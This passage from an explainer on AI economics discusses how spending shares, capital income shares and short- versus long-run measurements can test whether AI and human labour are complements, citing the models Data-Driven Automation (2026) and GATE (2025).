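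Spending is another test of complementarity. Suppose AI makes one task 100 times cheaper relative to the others. With an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, firms use 10 times as much of it relative to the other tasks but spend a tenth as much on it. With an elasticity of 2, they use 10,000 times as much and spend 100 times as much. So if spending on cheap AI services falls while their use grows, that could be a sign of strong complementarity.

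The share of income that goes to owners of machines and software is much less informative. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes two opposing effects when tasks don't substitute easily for one another. Automating new tasks raises the owners' share, while improving machines at tasks they already do lowers it. In that model the first effect is stronger, so the share rises despite the limited substitution.

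Any of these tests could give different answers over a month and over ten years. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on economic growth, uses one constant parameter for how human and AI labour combine, although according to its description the real pattern is probably richer and changes over time. In the first month after a company gets a much better model, its staff may spend longer waiting for experiments to finish. Over a few years, the company can build more data centres, retrain people and redesign the experiments, so a measurement from the first month would overstate the lasting bottleneck.
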